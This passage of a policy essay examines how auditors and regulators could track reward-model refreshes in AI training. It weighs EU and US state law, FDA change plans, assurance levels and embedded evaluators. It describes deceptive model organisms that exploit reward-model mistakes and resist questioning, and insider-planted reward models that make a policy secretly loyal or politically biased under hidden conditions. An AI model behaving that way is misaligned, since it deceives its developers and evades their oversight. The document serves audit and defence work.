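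The game can't establish that access to data decides whether an audit succeeds, because there were only four teams and their access to the model also varied. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from it. The data were also unusually helpful, since real training data may not include documents that explain what is wrong. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search for text about worrying AI behaviour found the documents just as well. A search based on one of the model's odd recipes found only other recipes, whereas the model's internal activity still pointed to reward-model mistakes.

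Black-box techniques did even worse on a later version of the deceptive model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated it with Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist questioning. Two techniques that had revealed something in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model revealed almost nothing from the new one. The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited various mistakes, but they didn't ask teams to audit the model, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have recognised what the feature meant.

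All of these experiments examined policies. A reward model may be easier to test, because an auditor can use it to score any answer without first getting the policy to write it. The auditor still has to guess which subject to test, and sometimes under which circumstances. If a reward model gave higher scores to answers favouring a politician only when the user sounded angry, it would pass a test that used only calm questions.

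### What fits within five hours

The comparisons can show an auditor where to look, for instance because one subject suddenly appears much more often. Querying the reward model can then show whether it learned a bias on that subject. Queries can also reveal leanings that came from the base model, which the comparisons can't show. But an auditor who has only queries can test only the suspicions they already have.

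Cursor's five-hour cycle is a useful benchmark for speed, though its reward may not come from a learned reward model. At the processor speed assumed earlier, a 70-billion-parameter reward model could score 10,000 pairs of 500-token answers in under eight minutes on eight H100s. Each pair contains about 750 words, which take a person about three minutes to read, so one person could read only about 100 pairs in five hours.

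| Test | Access needed | Possible in five hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings on a hidden probe set | Queries | Yes |
| Answers that differ only in whom they favour | Queries | Yes, if the auditor wrote them beforehand |
| Accuracy on stored comparisons | Queries and existing labels | Yes |
| Accuracy on 1,000 new comparisons | Queries, the policy's latest answers and labellers | Only with at least ten labellers |
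| Automated inspection of new comparisons | Data | Yes |
| People reading new comparisons | Data | About 100 per reader |
| Study of internal activity | Weights | Sometimes, but nobody could guarantee a result |
| Trial run to see what a policy learns | Weights and the training system | Probably not |

Automated inspection still creates work for people. If a monitor flags 1% of 10,000 new comparisons, one reader would need the whole five hours between refreshes to review those 100. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each of 144 refreshes in 30 days has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 76%. The update rule should therefore specify what happens after an alarm, such as keeping the old version in service while the auditor repeats the test on new pairs.

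A developer that refreshes its reward model often could run the query tests and automated inspection before each refresh and leave the slower tests for a weekly review of saved versions. But by the time a weekly review finds a fault, more than 30 later versions may have trained the policy.

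## Do present laws and audit schemes cover reward-model refreshes?

Most of the checks described so far depend on the developer to keep the old reward models, log the scores and let an outsider read the comparisons, and a developer may prefer not to. As of December 2026, the law gives an auditor only limited help. The EU requires developers to document how they train general-purpose models, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. But both sets of rules concentrate on released models, and many refreshes happen before release.

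### What the EU asks developers to document

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers who breach them. Under Article 53, developers must "draw up and keep up-to-date" technical documentation of each model, including its training process. Annex XI requires this documentation to include the key design choices, the origin of the data, how the developer filtered it, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, the documentation must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning.

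A developer that uses RLHF can hardly describe what it optimises for without mentioning its reward models, but the description could be very short. "We train the model to score well with reward models fitted to human preferences, which we retrain from time to time" would be true of the imaginary run with three reward models, even if a manager had replaced the labellers halfway through. On this reading, a refresh doesn't make the document out of date, so the developer doesn't have to update it. The EU's AI Office can ask to see the documentation and might expect more detail, but the Act doesn't mention reward models.

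Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release, so an investigator could see what a developer had claimed at different times. Developers of models with systemic risk also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* (2026), OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update these reports for its most capable models, and must revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities. A refresh that taught a model to favour one politician could leave its capabilities unchanged, so it might not trigger this required revision.

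A reward-model refresh may also happen too early in a model's development to be covered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties in the EU and California, applies its risk process to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A policy halfway through training often hasn't been deployed at all.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar, with the prominent exception of the Illinois audits. All three require developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks,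 publish transparency reports, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) mentions reinforcement learning only in its definition of a frontier model, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used for reinforcement learning. Training the 70-billion-parameter reward model from the earlier estimate would take about one five-millionth of that. Even if these operations count toward the total, a refresh would almost never bring a model within the law's scope.

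A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. A developer that refreshed its reward model fifty times before release would therefore publish one report, which wouldn't have to mention any of the refreshes.

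If a developer keeps training on live users, as Cursor does, each new version it ships is a deployment, and the question is whether that version is "substantially modified". The developer largely decides this itself, because its framework must describe how it makes that decision. It could choose a measurable standard, such as 10% disagreement with the first reward model on a probe set, but the Act doesn't require it to.

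The Act also requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This applies only to frontier models, which must be "designed for generality of output". A reward model produces a single score, so its weights probably fall outside the definition, even if the developer built it from a frontier model. The policy's weights are covered, but an insider who swaps the reward model doesn't edit them directly. The Act leaves unclear whether the swap counts as unauthorized modification of the policy. An engineer could argue that the company had authorised the training run, and the company could reply that it had never authorised anyone to train the policy on that reward.

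Such a swap also would not automatically count as a reportable incident. Unauthorised modification of weights qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A secretly loyal policy might qualify under another category if it deceived its developer to evade monitoring and materially raised catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the developer could discover the tampering and repair the policy without reporting it to the state.

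The annual audits are more promising. A large developer must hire a third party to check whether it has complied with the Act's framework requirements, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must comply with its own framework, so it could make its update rule enforceable by including it there. The auditor would then have to check compliance with the rule, and a breach could cost up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

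But a developer has little reason to take on this liability voluntarily. If it writes only "we review changes to training for safety" in its framework, the auditor can check little beyond whether the reviews happened. The framework is also about catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A developer could reasonably leave out reward changes that affect only tone or politics.

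The Act's publication deadline is also too long for refreshes. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it could amend an update rule and refresh its reward model 144 times, once every five hours, before the public learned of the amendment. The Act requires a developer to keep the audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but not to keep old reward models or score logs. An auditor who arrives in December might therefore be unable to re-score answers from January.

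Employees may notice what an annual audit misses. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, and the Act keeps reports about an officer's wrongdoing out of the updates that officer receives, which would help if the suspect were a chief executive. However, the channel is only for employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. That may exclude an engineer who works on reward models and almost certainly excludes an outside labeller.

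Davis Wright Tremaine's July 2026 comparison, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, notes that California and New York don't require independent audits, but it leaves out two California measures on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have created state-approved private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have set its own thresholds for which updates needed a new certificate, and could have included refreshes. AB 1405 focused on auditors, who would have had to enrol with the state. This would have helped developers find qualified auditors, but wouldn't have determined what developers had to record.

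| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it would require for a refresh during training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | A general description of training, which may not need to list each refresh |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | A revised risk report if the refresh changes a released model's capabilities |
| SB 53 | In force | At most, a report when the developer releases the resulting model |
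| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Illinois Act | Signed, with audits from 2028 | The same, plus an audit of any refresh rule in the developer's own framework |

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have already dealt with products that keep changing. A manufacturer of AI-enabled medical software in the United States would normally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. Since December 2022, federal law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again. FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan into three parts:

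1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it against criteria set beforehand and release the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them would do together.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on adults' X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of cases on a test set. The company could then add support for a new scanner without asking the FDA, but it would have to apply again to offer the software for children.

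The update rule proposed earlier includes close equivalents of the first two parts. The third would be a useful addition because it covers cumulative effects. Before the run, a developer would have to explain the combined effect that twenty permitted refreshes could have if each reversed 2% of preferences.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must normally repeat the conformity assessment when they substantially modify a system. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the changes were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment". The provider must also document how it will keep the system compliant as it changes. The high-risk duties don't yet apply, and refreshing a reward model during training would not by itself bring a general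 chat model under them.

Both provisions concern changes to a product, whereas a reward model is used to make one, which weakens the comparison in two ways. A manufacturer can test a new version of its X-ray software on stored images and learn a good deal about how it will perform. Lamparth's team showed that testing a reward model on stored answers can miss what a policy will learn from it. The manufacturer can also restore the old version if the new one is faulty, but restoring an old reward model does not undo what the policy has already learned.

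FDA rules on drug manufacturing are a closer comparison. A drug company can submit a comparability protocol, which is a plan for changing its manufacturing process and then testing whether the drug is still equivalent. A reward-model refresh likewise changes how the product is made, so the equivalent test would be to do a short trial run with each reward model and compare the resulting models.

Even so, a drug company wants its product to stay the same, while a developer refreshes a reward model to change the policy. The developer's plan would therefore need one list of what should change, such as how often labellers prefer the policy's answers, and another of what should stay the same, such as whether the policy criticises the developer as readily as it criticises a rival. The second list would be the main way to catch an insider.

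The FDA can also reject a weak plan. No authority can reject a developer's plan for refreshing reward models, so the developer could approve its own plan even if it is vague.

### Assurance levels and internal audit

Voluntary schemes come closer to tracking changes during a run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels and try to rule out significant deception at the highest.

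| Level | What the auditor can see of training | Could it follow refreshes? | Estimated readiness | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements about its training processes | No | Already possible | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs, subsets of the data and staff interviews | It could check a sample afterwards | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
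| AAL-3 | Training data, detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin, and continuous monitoring | Yes, if the monitoring includes the reward pathway | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Yes, even if insiders try to deceive the auditor | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

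The column on refreshes is inferred from the access at each level, since Brundage and colleagues don't discuss reward-model refreshes separately. Their readiness estimates date from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that large investments would begin soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

AAL-2 would be adequate for a careful developer that refreshes its reward model every few weeks. An auditor could pick three refreshes, read their approvals, repeat the acceptance tests and re-score some answers. AAL-2 would be a poor defence against an insider because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, it can miss long-running concealment and anything outside the samples.

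An AAL-3 audit could follow the whole run, but whether it caught a reward-model refresh would depend on what the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who confirms that a company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Retraining a reward model takes too little computing power to show up in that check, so the auditor would also need the reward server's logs. AAL-4 aims to detect small hidden training runs too.

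Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They expect companies to start with these levels, which are the least suited to tracking a changing reward model.

An AAL-3 certificate lapses when something material changes, which suits a product with occasional updates better than a reward model that is refreshed often. If every refresh counted as material, a developer that refreshed weekly would never hold a valid certificate for more than a week, but if none did, an insider could change the reward without affecting the certificate. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification. One option is to tie the certificate to an update rule, so that it stays valid while refreshes follow the rule and lapses when one breaks it.

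A developer could also use internal auditors, who work for the company or under contract to it and report to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. They expect findings about the model to go out of date fastest, and think model audits may be infeasible when the model changes quickly before release. Logging and access controls change more slowly.

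For refreshes, this suggests auditing the approval process for new reward models more often than the models themselves. An internal auditor could check weekly that each version passed its tests, that both approvers saw the evidence, and that the outside auditor received the fingerprint on time. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit supported by outside specialists, partly because this lets the company give different people different levels of access.

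The Code of Practice supports something like this. Its eighth commitment requires companies to assign responsibility for assurance about their management of systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them decide who does the work. Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is not independent enough to provide credible assurance. This seems right when the suspect is an executive, because an internal auditor would find it harder to report a founder who dominates the board than to report an engineer.

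### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Unlike annual auditors, these evaluators could watch refreshes as they happen.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, embedded evaluators would be able to observe training and talk to staff. But Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. From 2028, the arrangement might also conflict with Illinois rules that bar either the auditor or the developer from having a financial interest in the other.

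In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The date and reason for a reward-model refresh don't obviously belong to any of these. METR could publicly explain the nature of any removal and whether it agreed.

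Auditors with access may still lack the time to examine every refresh. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. At the reading speed assumed earlier, all six could read about 600 new comparisons in five hours if they did nothing else. They would need automated checks to flag the refreshes that deserve a closer look.

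OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. One claim it will test is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. OpenAI will provide checkpoints, relevant training data and "training intervention records". If these records include changes to reward models and graders, they would be the closest thing to a change record in any of these arrangements, though Apollo would still depend on OpenAI to have recorded every change.

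Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that someone had changed the labellers in the middle of a run, Apollo would need either OpenAI's attestation or the logs to report this as a finding. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could still say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The blogger welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI had promised.

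These arrangements are voluntary and, in Apollo's case, temporary. A developer could refresh its reward model the week after the evaluators left.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has also proposed requiring safety cases for training, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea before deployment. It calls for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", although it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

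The word "continuing" implies that developers should justify a run more than once. Several of the proposed safeguards also concern the reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of training datasets, graders tuned to penalise cheating, and a ban on showing automated graders the model's reasoning. OpenAI would also keep transcripts of what its agents did in storage that no one can overwrite.

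Tuning a grader changes the reward pathway, so a developer that followed this advice would give an auditor more changes to check. The safeguards in The Indian Express' account don't include a dated record of those changes. The transcripts would help an auditor find out what the policy had done, but re-scoring that behavior would still require the grader used at the time.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any one of them should be able to veto the run. This is a stronger check than requiring two signatures on a refresh, provided the managers see the refresh. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade answers. This would let a developer that discovered a compromised grader identify the policies trained with it.

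By November the proposal had been at least partly adopted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal to external use. A refresh normally happens within the research stage, so it wouldn't trigger one of these reviews by itself. A safety case could close this gap by including the update rule among its assumptions. Any refresh outside the rule would then invalidate the safety case and pause the run until the managers had reviewed the case again.

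The latest proposals don't address reward-model refreshes. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI wants shared safety standards that limit how capable models may become. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledges that this measure misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would be even less suited to detecting a new preference in a reward model. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

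### Secrecy, delay and privacy

Developers' most serious practical objection to this kind of scrutiny is that it could expose trade secrets. Labelling instructions and reward weights could be very useful to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that evaluators might take confidential information to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

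Developers can limit the risk without refusing access. Under the Illinois Act, they can require auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing sensitive material among auditors so that few people see all of it. Auditors don't need to publish the instructions or weights. A public report could give the number of refreshes, how many followed the rule, and what the auditor couldn't check. The full evidence could go to the board or a regulator.

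Reuters reports that one safeguard under discussion is to have company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. This would expose any hidden probe set. Brundage and colleagues would prevent the company from observing tests. Staff could still check what evaluators take out of the room without seeing what they type.

One reasonable objection to approving every refresh separately is that it would delay training. If training had to stop for two days while an outside auditor approved each refresh, a developer that refreshed weekly would lose about 29% of its training time, and a five-hour cycle would be impossible. An update rule avoids most of this delay because the auditor approves the rule once and checks the refreshes as they happen or afterwards. Only changes outside the rule would have to wait for approval.

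Some delay would remain. Gomez and colleagues accept that frequent audits create friction for development teams, and OpenAI admits that its new requirements slow its releases. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also complained that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage when it did not know whether other companies apply comparable standards. This complaint supports giving every large developer the same duties more than it supports having none, particularly since an undetected bad refresh might force a developer to repeat weeks of training.

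A developer could also object that comparison data contain information about the labellers. An auditor may need to know whether the labellers changed, but rarely needs their names. The labelling company could give each person a random code that stays the same across batches. The auditor would then notice if five new codes suddenly accounted for half of the labels. Codes don't make people fully anonymous, especially in a small group of specialists, so the developer should still restrict who can see them. The labelling company could keep the list of names and open it only for an investigation into suspected tampering.

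Conversations from real users need more care because they may contain medical or financial details. Software could remove obvious identifiers from a copy before an auditor reads it in a secure room. The original would have to stay unedited, because editing it would change its fingerprint and could change its reward-model score.
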